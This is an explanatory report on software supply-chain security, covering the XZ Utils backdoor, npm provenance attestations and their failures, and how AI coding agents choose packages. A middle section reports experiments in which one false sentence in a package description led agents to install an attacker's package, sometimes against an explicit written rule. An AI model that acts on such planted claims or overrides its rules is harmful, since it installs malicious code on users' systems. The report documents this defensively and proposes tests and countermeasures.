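Both searches found the attacker, Jia Tan, but the other five people they flagged were honest. By the first search's measures, Contributor A looks more suspicious than Jia Tan, because A gained the same power in a fifth of the time and used it more often. Yet A was a good successor whom the old maintainer had met. Projects need newcomers who work hard and take over, and these people look much like Jia Tan in the data.

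Five false alarms in 20 projects is manageable, but at the same rate, a company that relies on 1,000 projects would have about 250 honest people to investigate and quite possibly no attackers to find. Nealon cleared the five by looking at employers' websites, maintainer lists and old email addresses. That method works less well for volunteers who can't point to an employer. Nealon stresses that people have legitimate reasons to use an alias and advises investigators not to presume malice.

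Finding Jia Tan is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Nealon designed the searches around that attack. Nobody knows how well they would detect other attacks. The first search misses anyone who writes changes directly into a repository without a pull request. The second would probably have missed the event-stream attacker, who had worked for only a few weeks on a project with seven years of history. Neither search covers the sale of a whole project. Because of the four-year limit, anyone who first ran the search late would miss an exceptionally patient attacker.

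The approach's main advantage is that it can give early warning. Jia Tan's first unreviewed merge came in December 2022, about 14 months before the release that contained the attack. A distribution warned then, while the code was apparently still harmless, could have asked for a second reviewer. That request would have been reasonable even if Jia Tan had been honest.

*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues, 2025) looks for more kinds of unusual behaviour in the XZ records. From January 2022 to June 2024, Jia Tan changed an average of 132 lines per file in each commit, compared with 47 for Collin. Jia Tan's influence across the code, measured by who had worked on which files, peaked around the times of the malicious changes, and the backdoor was added at unusual hours.

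Each of these signs has an innocent explanation. Jia Tan contributed many translations and documents, which can add hundreds of lines at once. Welsh and colleagues note that harmless code had sometimes arrived at odd hours too. They also sorted Jia Tan's GitHub messages by writing style and found that two groups fitted best, which might mean that two people shared the account. But this kind of algorithm will divide almost any collection into groups, and one person may write differently when welcoming a contributor and when arguing about a bug.

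Welsh and colleagues would combine these signs to decide which parts of the software need intensive testing, not to prove that anyone is malicious. They would set alarm levels by observing normal projects, but they haven't done so yet and have studied only one attack. Using the signs to direct scarce reviewing time places little burden on honest newcomers, since the extra scrutiny falls on their code.

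### The number of maintainers

A registry's list of maintainers shows how many accounts can publish, but not whether those accounts belong to different people or whether the maintainers review each other's releases. An attacker can create a second account for free, but imitating a second person with an independent reputation takes a long time.

It helps to distinguish contributors from publishers. Event-stream had 33 contributors, but one new publisher was enough to compromise it. XZ Utils had two maintainers just before the attack, and the second was the attacker.

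The number of people who must approve a release matters more than the number who can publish, and adding publishers can even make a package less safe. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten people can publish and each independently has a 1% chance of having their account stolen in a given year. If any of them can publish alone, the chance that a thief gets the access needed is about 9.6%. If every release needs approval from two of them, a thief needs two accounts, and the chance of that is about 0.4%. In practice the thefts may not be independent, since one phishing campaign could catch several colleagues.

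A package can be compromised even when a company publishes it. According to SANS Internet Storm Center, on 1 June 2026 an attacker used one Red Hat employee's GitHub account to compromise at least 32 of the company's npm packages, which together had about 80,000 downloads a week.

A two-person rule also makes a slow trust-building attack harder, because the attacker has to deceive a colleague during the attack as well as before it. The rule might not have protected XZ Utils, since Collin had little time and had come to rely on Jia Tan. Registries usually show who can publish but not whether a second person must approve, so a user may have to check the project's rules or ask.

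### Verified identity

The weakest kind of verification confirms only that a message came from its stated address. Apostol reports that Kai Gritun's email to Lawson passed two standard checks of this kind, SPF and DKIM. The checks worked correctly, even though the sender was an AI agent using an invented human name.

A stronger check links an account to an employer or a legal identity. This proves that a particular person controlled the account at the time of the check. That person could lose their job, their reputation and possibly their freedom if they took part in an attack, which deters people within reach of the police. It is a weaker deterrent for a foreign intelligence service or for someone paid to lend their name. An attacker with enough money can pay such a person to pass the check, and one with enough skill can steal an account that has already been verified.

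A real name doesn't prove good intentions, and the publisher of the malicious postmark-mcp package apparently used one. A check also can't rule out that someone will later steal the maintainer's credentials, as the Red Hat attack shows.

Re-establishing an identity after it has been stolen is even harder. The contributor in the Fedora case proposed marking everything he had personally verified with a codeword, but he announced the codeword on the public list, so anyone who read it there could have used it. A secret agreed on beforehand, or a call from a colleague who knew his voice, would have been better evidence, though voices are easier to imitate now than they were.

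Requiring legal names would also exclude honest volunteers who use an alias for safety or privacy. A project could require them only from the few people who publish software that many others rely on.

### How a provenance attestation works

These signals all concern people, whereas a provenance attestation is a signed record of which source code and build process produced the release. npm packages get one automatically when they use Trusted Publishing, which npm introduced in July 2025 so that maintainers no longer had to store long-lived passwords for publishing. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) describes the main steps.

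1. The maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository, and which workflow file in it, may publish the package. A workflow is a list of automated steps, such as testing and building the software.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed token that identifies the repository and the workflow.
3. npm compares the token with the maintainer's settings and, if they match, exchanges it for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
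4. The system signs a record connecting the finished package file to the repository, the workflow and the version of the source code. Users can then check the signature and confirm that they received the same file.

The XZ attacker, Jia Tan, put a modified build script in the release archive but not in the repository. If users had accepted only archives that an automated process had built from the repository, the attacker would have had to put the script there too. Reviewers could then have compared it with the standard copy, though someone would still have had to do so.

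A missing attestation can also be a warning. AutoDoc Security Notes' *Last week I told you to check provenance* discusses an attack on Axios, a popular npm package for sending web requests. Axios releases normally come with attestations, but the malicious versions had none because the attacker published them by hand with a stolen token. This warning works only for packages that regularly have attestations.

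An attestation can't show that the source code is harmless or that anybody reviewed it. A hostile maintainer doesn't need to fake the signature, which would take great skill, because any package owner can set up Trusted Publishing in a few minutes. The malicious release will then carry a valid attestation that correctly names the attacker's own repository. Against a slow trust-building attack, an attestation mainly ensures that the malicious code is somewhere users can inspect it.

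### Valid attestations on harmful releases

In 2026, attackers who had not spent years earning trust also managed to publish malicious releases with valid attestations.

On 11 May, someone published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a family of tools for building websites. According to SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for build security, the attacker first got harmful code into a cache of files that the release process reused. When the process ran, that code took the identity token from the machine's memory and published directly to npm. The attestations named the correct repository and workflow, but SLSA concludes that valid provenance did not protect users in this case.

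The Red Hat attack three weeks later used a simpler method. The attacker used the employee's account to add malicious workflows to the company's repositories, and its own build process then produced and signed the harmful packages.

In August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of a code-generation package, all with valid provenance. The malware collected cloud credentials and used what it found to republish itself in other registries, according to Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm*. In September, the security company CloudSEK linked another campaign to a compromised npm package with a valid attestation, according to Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026).

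The TanStack and Red Hat signatures worked as designed. The attackers had taken over part of the process that the attestations describe, and the descriptions were accurate. A user who checked only for a valid signature would have accepted all of these releases. In the Red Hat case, a user who also compared the workflow with the one behind the previous release might have noticed the change. The TanStack releases came from the usual workflow, so the same comparison would not have helped.

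### The flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing

In October 2026, researchers at Bloom Security disclosed a different problem, in how npm recognised a repository. GitHub gives each repository a permanent number, and the identity token includes it. But npm relied on the repository's address, which combines the owner's name and the project's name. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, its old address could become available to someone else. Whoever claimed it could then publish new versions of the package without stealing any credential. Zorz reports that such a release would also have carried a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository.

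The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) explains that the flaw affected only settings that nobody had yet used to publish, because npm tied the package to the permanent number after the first successful release. GitHub also blocks the reuse of some previously popular repository names. Bloom took this into account and still counted more than 1,500 exposed packages. They had over a million downloads a month in total, or several hundred each on average, so most were obscure.

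Bloom reported the problem on 6 June and demonstrated the attack on a package of its own. On 2 October GitHub announced that an unused publishing setting would expire after 48 hours. Golan Myers, the Bloom researcher who described the flaw, said nobody knows whether an attacker used it before then.

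## Test which signals the agent acts on

Shen and Sood couldn't detect any effect of extra stars on human developers, but an AI agent may respond differently. It may also ignore its instructions, so a company that tells its agent to prefer established packages can't assume that it will. The company can test this by offering the agent packages that differ in one respect and counting how often it installs each one. The result also shows whether an attacker would have to earn or fake downloads to get a package chosen, or would only have to add a sentence to its description.

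### What reaches the model

A signal can influence the choice only if the model receives it, and a registry's website often shows more than an agent gets.

| What the agent is doing | What the model usually sees | Reputation signals that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a package from memory | The request and the project's files | Whatever fame the package had in the training data |
| Searching a package registry | Names, versions and descriptions, sometimes with dates and downloads | Those the search returns |
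| Searching ClawHub for a skill | Names, descriptions, download counts and rank | Downloads and rank |
| Calling a tool on an installed MCP server | Server name, tool name, description and parameters | None, unless the publisher mentions them in the description |

A registry can return different fields through its website, API and command-line tool. The only reliable way to check which fields the agent sees is to save the exact text that the harness passes to the model during a few ordinary tasks. If that text doesn't include weekly downloads, the agent can't apply a rule about them unless it looks them up elsewhere.

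The last row of the table matters most for MCP servers. When an agent chooses between two installed tools, it doesn't see who has published them or for how long, so any check on the publisher has to happen before installation.

### One false sentence against 4.21 million downloads

Louck and colleagues tested whether a publisher could get agents to choose its package by lying about a competitor. They constructed 24 pairs of packages for four registries and asked agents to choose one from each pair. Each pair came in three versions, making 72 decisions in total, and the release dates and other structured fields favoured the honest package narrowly, moderately or strongly depending on the version.

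The attacker in this experiment can write only the description of its own package. In the connection-pooling pair, connreef had 4.21 million weekly downloads and poolwarden had 61,000. Poolwarden's description falsely claimed that connreef's development had been frozen and that poolwarden was its maintained successor. The description contained no instruction to the agent and no hidden text. An agent that installed poolwarden acknowledged that poolwarden's last release was older than connreef's, then cited the description as proof that poolwarden was the successor.

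With such a sentence, Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite chose the attacker's package in all 72 decisions, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss:120b chose it in 59. Without the sentence, neither model chose the wrong package in 180 decisions on a slightly larger set of pairs, so both could read the structured fields correctly.

A valid provenance signature on the package made almost no difference, and the attack still succeeded in 69 of 72 decisions. In half the replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the false claim. The signature was genuine, but it couldn't show whether the publisher was telling the truth about somebody else's package.

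Thirteen further models chose the attacker's package in 426 of 840 decisions, or 50.7%, but the rate varied widely by model. GPT-5.5 chose it in none of 24 decisions, Grok 4.3 in 3 of 72, and Mistral NeMo in 63 of 72, or 87.5%. Claude Opus 5 chose it in 10 of 24, a higher rate than several smaller models. Decisions by the same model tend to resemble one another, and after allowing for this, Louck and colleagues put the average between 36.6% and 64.2%. A company that uses one agent needs the figure for its own model, and the average is of little use to it.

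An agent also doesn't always install the package it says it would. When Louck and colleagues gave gpt-oss:120b an installation tool, it called the tool with the attacker's package in 58 of 72 decisions, almost the same total as when it answered in prose. But the two methods gave different results in 19 of the 72 cases, and the totals were close because those differences nearly cancelled out. With the tool, GPT-5.5 again never chose the attacker's package, this time in 72 decisions, and Claude Opus 5 chose it in 43.

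These results don't show how much 4.21 million downloads influence an agent's choice, because Connreef also had a newer release and the task asked for an actively maintained package, not a popular one. An experiment that changed only the download count might show that it matters a good deal.

The false sentences were also written for the experiment. Louck and colleagues examined 353 comparisons between real npm packages and found three in which one publisher made a claim about the other's package. Removing that text changed none of the agent's choices. The attack is therefore possible but appears uncommon, at least in that sample.

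The attack can be much weaker when the agent chooses by a value it can read directly. In a shopping version of the test, the agent had to choose by the displayed star rating, and sentences disputing the rating changed only 4 of 59 choices.

A sentence like this could bring a patient attacker users much sooner than good work alone. But a public lie about a famous package may provoke a complaint from its maintainers, which such an attacker tries to avoid.

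### Written rules, warning labels and deletion

Giving the agent a stricter rule may not stop it from acting on false text. Louck and colleagues told gemini-3.1-flash-lite to pick the package with the more recent `last_publish` date and a `deprecated` field set to false. A short program could follow that rule without error, but the model still chose the attacker's package in 45 of 72 decisions. In one reply, it quoted both dates correctly, noted which was newer, and installed the other package because a false sentence described it as the successor. Without the false sentence, the model made no mistakes under the same rule.

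This is the clearest evidence that a written policy can fail even when the agent has received and understood it and has the relevant facts. It comes from one model and one wording, so the 62.5% failure rate is weak evidence of how often other agents would fail.

Louck and colleagues also tried labeling each description as a statement by its own publisher, but the attack still succeeded in all 72 decisions. The model repeated that the publisher had made the claim, then treated it as fact. Adding a warning that nobody had checked statements about other packages reduced the successes to 51, but the label and warning together also changed 9.3% of choices between ordinary packages. Attaching a note to the suspicious sentence itself worked much better, leaving three successes in which the model mistook the note for an official registry warning about the honest package.

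Deleting text works better than commenting on it. The attack on gemini-3.1-flash-lite never succeeded when all descriptions were removed. But agents need some of the information in descriptions, and removing them changed 21.0% of that model's choices between real npm packages and 12.7% of gpt-oss:120b's.

Louck and colleagues prefer to delete only the sentence in which a publisher makes a claim about someone else's package, because the publisher lacks what they call "standing" to make it. A publisher has standing to describe its own package but not to announce that a rival has closed. A program can often determine standing by comparing the publisher's identity with the subject of the sentence, without checking whether the sentence is true. Deleting the sentence changed only 2.6% and 0.9% of the two models' ordinary choices. Across the thirteen other models, 44 of the 426 successful attacks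 still worked after the deletion. Some of those had nothing to do with the sentence, because one model often mistook the earlier of two dates for the later.

The method would also delete a true warning that another package has a security flaw, unless the registry had listed who may issue such warnings. It doesn't remove anything publishers write about themselves, and the publisher of a long con can usually describe its own package truthfully until the attack release.

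If a company has a rule that a program can apply, such as a minimum package age, it is safer for the program to remove packages that break the rule before the model sees the list. The model then makes only the choices that need judgment.

### Ratings, reviews and position in a mock shop

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly popularity signals affect agents, although the agents were shopping for household goods rather than software. The simulator, ACES, shows an agent eight Amazon listings from one category, such as staplers or toothpaste, in two rows of four. The agent has to pick one for a typical buyer.

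In 500 scenarios for each of eight categories, the researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, average ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly added badges such as "Overall Pick" and "Sponsored". Because they assigned these signals at random, a consistent shift in the agent's choices shows the effect of the signal rather than some hidden quality of the product.

#### The conditional logit model

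To separate these effects, Allouah and colleagues used a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics for studying choices from a list. It gives each product a score, U, made up of contributions from its position, badges, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. The probability that the agent picks product i is

P(i) = exp(U_i) / [exp(U_1) + exp(U_2) + … + exp(U_8)].

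A product with a higher score gets a larger share, and the eight shares add up to one. Anything that raises all eight scores equally cancels out, so only differences between products on the same page matter. Fitting the model means finding the weights, or coefficients, that make the agent's actual choices most probable.

A coefficient is easiest to understand as a change in odds, the probability that the agent picks a product divided by the probability that it doesn't. For GPT-4.1, the coefficient on the natural logarithm of the number of reviews was 0.739. Take a product that it picks 10% of the time, and double the product's reviews:

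1. The score rises by 0.739 × ln 2, which is 0.512.
2. The odds are multiplied by exp(0.512), which is 1.67.
3. The old odds were 0.10/0.90, or 0.111, so the new odds are 0.185.
4. The new probability is 0.185/1.185, or 15.6%.

The same calculation with the other coefficients gives the table below. Each figure is the new probability that the agent picks a product it would otherwise pick 10% of the time.

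| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Average rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Because the model uses the logarithm of the review count, going from 50 reviews to 100 has the same effect as going from 50,000 to 100,000. If agents treated download counts this way, a new package could gain as much from a few dozen fake downloads as a famous one could from millions.

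Position often mattered more than reviews. Claude Sonnet 4 had a 4.5% chance of picking a product in the bottom right corner, and was about five times as likely to pick the same product in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards the right. The effect persisted when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page, and telling them to ignore position did little to reduce it. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

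Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview in a later poster, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. The models were still more likely to choose products with higher ratings, more reviews or the platform's endorsement, and less likely to choose those with a sponsored tag. The effect of a product's position still varied by model. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* used a separate web shop and also found that ratings, prices and psychological nudges substantially changed agents' choices.

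#### How far shopping resembles software

Shopping is an imperfect analogy for choosing software. The ACES agents had no particular requirements to meet, while a coding agent usually has a specific problem and can test whether a package solves it. Models also have a lot of information about well-known packages before they search. A bad package also carries risks that most bad purchases don't, such as exposing passwords.

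So nobody should apply the 0.739 to npm downloads. But an agent can respond more strongly to a platform's endorsement, or to a place on the page, than to a doubling of the count people worry about. That would fit ClawHub, where Silverfort inflated its skill's download count, which also moved the skill to the top of the list.

### How agents choose between installed tools

Li and colleagues ran a closer equivalent for MCP. In metadata for 367,174 tools, they found that many had the same name and function but different parameters, the input fields that a model fills in when it calls a tool. The 169 tools called `send_email` used 78 different sets of parameters.

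Their experiments offered a model two, three or five tools that could all do the requested job. In the main comparisons, the tools differed in one respect: the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the parameters. The researchers used a random two-letter suffix to distinguish the tools and rotated their order so that each appeared equally often in every position. They tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus on five tasks. They then used a conditional logit model to separate the effect of each change from the effect of position.

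Parameter format affected the models' choices most. Among the clear effects in the three-tool tests, the median coefficient size was 3.82 for parameters and 1.48 for server names. Position aside, a coefficient of 3.82 means a model would pick the favoured tool 96% of the time against two others, compared with 69% for a coefficient of 1.48 and 33% by chance. Most models preferred separate fields, such as `owner` and `repo`, to one combined field. Descriptions that explained the parameters also helped. Tool names rarely made a clear difference.

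A model's preference for one tool over another can reflect how well the tool seems to fit the request. When Li and colleagues changed an email tool's `to` field to `recipient_id`, the five models picked that tool 1% to 10% of the time. When they changed it to `receiver`, the rate was 35% to 51%. The models may have taken `recipient_id` to mean an internal identifier, which the request didn't supply, and the drop disappeared when the field had the same description in both tools. When a request asked for a copy to a second person and only one tool had a field for it, all five models picked that tool every time.

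When the tools had no important differences, the models chose mostly by position. Given two tools for placing an order that differed only in a name, all five models picked whichever tool came first in 92% to 100% of trials.

The publisher writes all of these fields and can change them freely. Suppose a user has installed two email servers, one from a company with ten years of customers and one from a stranger. The agent will give the emails to the stranger's server if its parameters fit the request better, regardless of the company's record. Keeping only one tool installed for each job avoids the problem.

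These were single requests in English, and no tool ran. Li and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could and otherwise set it to the minimum. An agent that reasons for longer or reads the server's documentation might choose differently.

### A test procedure

A company can combine these methods to test which signals sway its own agent. An agent that passes can still be fooled by a slow trust-building attack. For example, an agent that correctly interpreted every public fact about XZ Utils in February 2024 would have had good reason to install it.

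1. Save the exact text that the model sees during ordinary installations, and list the fields in it.
2. Build a private catalogue of harmless packages in the same format, on the company's own machines. Publish nothing to a real registry.
3. Give the packages invented names, and swap the names between versions of the test. Models have firm preferences among real products. In Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026), all seven model configurations favoured pnpm as a package manager, and npm appeared in all 42 answers without once coming first.
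4. Change one field at a time, such as downloads, publication date or a sentence in the description, and keep everything else the same.
5. Show every set of packages in each possible order, or rotate the positions evenly if there are too many orders. *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents* does this by showing each pair of hotels twice, the second time with the order swapped.
6. Let the agent run in an isolated environment and record the install command, because its stated choice may differ.
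7. Include some pairs with one clearly correct answer, such as a package that lacks a required function. An agent that often fails these may not be reading the entries at all.
8. Write down the acceptable result before starting.
9. Repeat the test after each model upgrade, and after changes to the harness or the agent's instructions.

Real packages differ in several ways at once, so a few tests should vary several fields together. Li and colleagues did this with pairs of email tools and found that position mattered less than it had when only one field differed. Parameter names still had the largest effect for four of the five models.

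The company should also run the test with and without its written policy in the agent's instructions. If the results are the same, the policy isn't affecting the agent.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a company wants to know whether its agent responds to download counts. It creates 100 pairs of packages that differ only in name and weekly downloads, with 40,000 downloads for one package and 2,000 for the other. The agent chooses from each pair twice, once in each order, making 200 decisions in total. The company repeats the test after a model upgrade.

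| Result | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks the more downloaded package when it comes first | 88 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Agent picks the more downloaded package when it comes second | 62 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| Agent picks the more downloaded package, both orders | 150 of 200 (75%) | 114 of 200 (57%) |
| Agent picks whichever package comes first | 126 of 200 (63%) | 146 of 200 (73%) |

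Before the upgrade, the agent picks the more downloaded package 75% of the time. A 95% interval shows how far chance could have moved that figure. The two decisions about each pair are related, so each pair is best treated as a single observation. A pair scores 1 if the agent picks the more downloaded package both times, 0.5 if it does so once and 0 if it never does. In this example, 58 pairs score 1, 34 score 0.5 and 8 score 0, which gives an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.32. The standard error is 0.32 divided by the square root of 100, or 0.032. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.063, so the interval runs from 68.7% to 81.3%. This is well above 50%, so the download count is influencing the agent.

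The company should decide what result is acceptable before it runs the test, because whether 75% is good depends on its policy. At 75%, the agent is breaking a policy that tells it to ignore downloads. It would also break a policy that tells it to take the more widely used of two equal packages, because it picks the other one in a quarter of its decisions.

The conditional logit model separates the effect of downloads from the effect of position. When the more downloaded package comes first, the two effects add, and the odds that the agent chooses it are 88 to 12, which have a natural logarithm of 1.99. When it comes second, the position effect subtracts from the download effect, and the odds are 62 to 38, with a logarithm of 0.49. Half the sum of these logarithms, 1.24, is the coefficient for downloads, and half the difference, 0.75, is the coefficient for coming first.

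After the upgrade, the same calculation gives 0.36 for downloads and 1.02 for coming first. The new model is easier to sway by rank, so the upgrade helps an attacker who can reach the top of a search page, though a company worried only about fake downloads might welcome the fall from 75% to 57%. Shuffling the results before the model sees them would remove the advantage of ranking first, but it would also discard any useful information in the ranking.

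A hundred pairs are enough to detect an influence of this size but too few to show that a dangerous mistake is rare. GPT-5.5 resisted the false sentence in all 24 of its decisions in the thirteen-model comparison. When a test has no failures in n independent trials, the interval that Louck and colleagues use for the failure rate extends up to 3.84/(n + 3.84), which is 13.8% for 24 trials. The 24 decisions came from only eight pairs of packages, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Even after 300 independent trials without a failure, the failure rate could be as high as 1.3%. At that rate, an agent that met such sentences in 500 searches a month would install the wrong package in about six of them.

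## Combine the evidence into an admission decision

An agent can read every signal correctly and still combine them badly, for instance by treating ten weak signals of honesty as one strong proof. A company can avoid this by estimating how much each signal should change its assessment of the risk. It also has to consider what the package could damage and whether the project needs it.

### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

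The estimate starts with the prior odds, the ratio of hostile to honest packages among those the company might consider. These odds depend heavily on where the packages come from. In *SourceBroken*, Montaruli, Ponta and colleagues (2025) counted 210 malicious and 48,456 benign packages among those with releases on PyPI during 80 days in late 2024, or odds of about 1 to 231. If 17% of ClawHub's early skills were malicious, the odds there were about 1 to 5. For a library that has run on millions of machines for ten years, the odds are presumably far lower than either.

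Each signal then changes the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the signal is from a hostile publisher divided by how probable it is from an honest one:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

A ratio below 1 makes hostility less likely, and a ratio above 1 makes it more likely.

This example of screening by account age uses invented numbers. Hasty attackers publish harmful code within days, while patient attackers build trust slowly before they attack. Suppose 80% of honest publishers, 5% of hasty attackers and all patient attackers have accounts more than two years old. A company considers packages from 10,000 honest publishers, 40 hasty attackers and one patient attacker, and rejects every package from an account under two years old.

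| | Honest | Hasty attackers | Patient attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers before the rule | 10,000 | 40 | 1 |
| Share with an old account | 80% | 5% | 100% |
| Publishers after the rule | 8,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Likelihood ratio of an old account | | 0.0625 | 1.25 |
| Odds before the rule | | 1 to 250 | 1 to 10,000 |
| Odds after the rule | | 1 to 4,000 | 1 to 8,000 |

The rule cuts the odds that an admitted publisher is a hasty attacker to a sixteenth of what they were. It doesn't help against patient attackers. The odds that an admitted publisher is one rise slightly, because the rule removes some honest publishers but no patient attackers. It also turns away 2,000 honest publishers to stop 38 attackers, or about 53 for each attacker stopped.

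A single ratio for all attackers would hide this difference. Three of the 41 attackers, or 7.3%, have old accounts, and dividing that by 80% gives a reassuringly low ratio of 0.09. A company using collections of known malware would get similar ratios, because few recorded attacks are long cons. If it then added more signals of the same kind, its estimate of the risk would fall towards zero even though the patient attacker remained among the candidates. It is safer to do the calculation twice, once for each kind of attacker.

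Reading the code can help against both. Suppose a reviewer finds nothing wrong in 98% of honest releases and in 40% of releases that contain a patient attacker's harmful code. A clean review then multiplies the odds that a release contains such code by 0.41 (40/98), which cuts them by more than half. But if the attacker hasn't struck yet, the release is harmless and the reviewer is right to find nothing. A clean review is therefore a reason to install the reviewed release, but it is very weak evidence about the publisher's next one, which needs its own inspection.

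### Signals that move together

A company can multiply several ratios only if the signals are independent both among honest publishers and among hostile ones. Within each group, having one signal must not make another more likely. Reputation signals often don't meet this condition.

A score that adds up evidence can rate malicious packages above benign ones. SourceRank, published by the website Libraries.io, adds up 18 measurements of a package's popularity and quality. Five of them depend on the publisher's link to the package's source repository: basic information, the presence of a repository, a README file, stars and contributors. Libraries.io doesn't check that the repository belongs to the package, so a malicious package that links to a famous project gets credit for that project's stars and contributors. Montaruli and colleagues found such links in 15 of the malicious packages in their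 PyPI sample. Those 15 had an average score of 10, compared with 7.75 for benign packages.

Suppose each of the five signals appears in 80% of honest packages and 40% of hostile ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.5. Multiplying the five ratios gives 1/32, so if the odds that a package is hostile start at 1 to 100, they fall to 1 to 3,200. But if all five signals come from one link, they amount to one signal, and the odds fall only to 1 to 200. A company that counted all five separately would underestimate the odds by a factor of sixteen.

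Reviewers can avoid counting the same evidence twice by estimating how likely each new signal is among honest and hostile publishers who already show the earlier signals. If every package with a repository link also has a README, whether its publisher is honest or hostile, the README has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. A scoring system that adds points for each signal without this adjustment also double-counts, because adding the logarithms of ratios is equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

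Montaruli and colleagues also tested how well SourceRank identifies malware. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious packages caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On an older research collection, the best cut-off scored 94.5%. On the recent PyPI packages, the same cut-off scored 3.66%, and no cut-off scored above 14.87%. SourceRank did well on the older collection mostly because others had already caught the malware. It subtracts five points from a package once Libraries.io marks it as removed from the registry, and the malicious packages in the older collection had already received this penalty. In the recent sample, Libraries.io had marked only six of the 210 as removed after five months.

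The low F1 score partly reflects how rare malware is. In the same sample, a test that caught 80% of malicious packages and wrongly flagged only 5% of benign ones would have an F1 score of about 12%, because it would raise 168 correct alarms and about 2,400 false ones. So SourceRank's parts may still carry some information, but the total can't be used to decide which packages to admit.

### Many accounts, one person

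Endorsements raise a similar problem, because ten endorsers may all be the same person. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), asks whether computers that know each other only through messages can prevent this without a central authority. Two accounts can show that they belong to different parties only by doing something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same moment. Douceur proves that such tests have several weaknesses:

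- A party with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as 50 participants.
- If the tests happen at different times, one party can reuse the same resources for any number of accounts.
- If a few accepted accounts can vouch for a newcomer, an attacker who controls that many can admit as many more as they like.
- If honest members don't coordinate when they test newcomers, an attacker with the resources for only one account can still get several. With 600 honest members and three vouchers required, the attacker can get 200.

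Open-source projects are close to the worst case. They accept newcomers at any time and usually judge them by whether they do useful work. One person with a language model can now do such work under many names.

According to Douceur, the only complete solution to Sybil attacks is a trusted authority that gives each party one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that he offers no way to ensure this, and that in practice somebody has to check people manually or in person. The authority also has to find and cancel stolen identities. A registry is a central authority, but it usually confirms little more than control of an email address.

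Even a perfect identity authority would prove only that two accounts belong to two different people. That would have made it harder to create the fake accounts that may have pressed Lasse Collin to share control of XZ Utils, but one verified person could still have done everything that Jia Tan did.

### Trust that starts from someone you know

A star count gives every account equal weight. Measures such as Google's PageRank give more weight to endorsements from well-endorsed accounts, but they use only the pattern of who endorses whom. Such measures are called symmetric because swapping the names on the accounts would swap their scores. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation measure can resist fake identities, though some asymmetric ones can, as *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recounts.

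If an attacker creates a fake copy of the entire community, with a fake account for every real one and the same endorsements among them, the most trusted real person has a fake double in exactly the same position. A symmetric measure must therefore give both the same score. *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides (Loiseau, 2016), gives a stronger version of the theorem, under which no symmetric measure is safe even if the attacker may add only one fake account.

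These theorems show that an attack on a symmetric count is always possible, however the count is adjusted, but it is not always easy. GitHub's Trending page still kept out most of the projects with fake stars.

An asymmetric measure starts from somebody the user already trusts. One example is maximum flow, which limits how much trust can pass through each link between people. Suppose a company trusts a reviewer, Ana, up to 10 units, and Ana trusts a newcomer up to 1 unit. The newcomer opens 1,000 accounts that all recommend the same package. The package would score 1,000 in a simple count of recommendations, but under maximum flow it receives at most 1 unit of trust, because all the trust has to pass through Ana's link to the newcomer.

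The newcomer could instead spread the accounts over 1,000 packages. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that under maximum flow each fake account can gain a little reputation, and that these gains add up. If 1 unit of trust were enough to install a low-risk package, the company could admit all 1,000. It therefore needs a limit for each package and a combined limit for all packages that rely on Ana's word for one newcomer. Loiseau and Stannat et al. disagree about whether fake accounts can still improve an attacker's rank under maximum flow, but a company that requires a fixed amount of trust doesn't need to rank anyone.

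#### Shared code audits

Shared code audits apply the same principle to software. With cargo-vet, a Mozilla tool for Rust packages, a reviewer records that a particular version of a package meets a stated standard, such as being safe to run on a developer's machine. Other organisations can import these audits, and each decides whose to accept. A reviewer can also certify just the differences between two versions, which makes later reviews quicker. A company that imports audits only from two firms it knows would never see 1,000 favourable audits that an attacker published under invented names.

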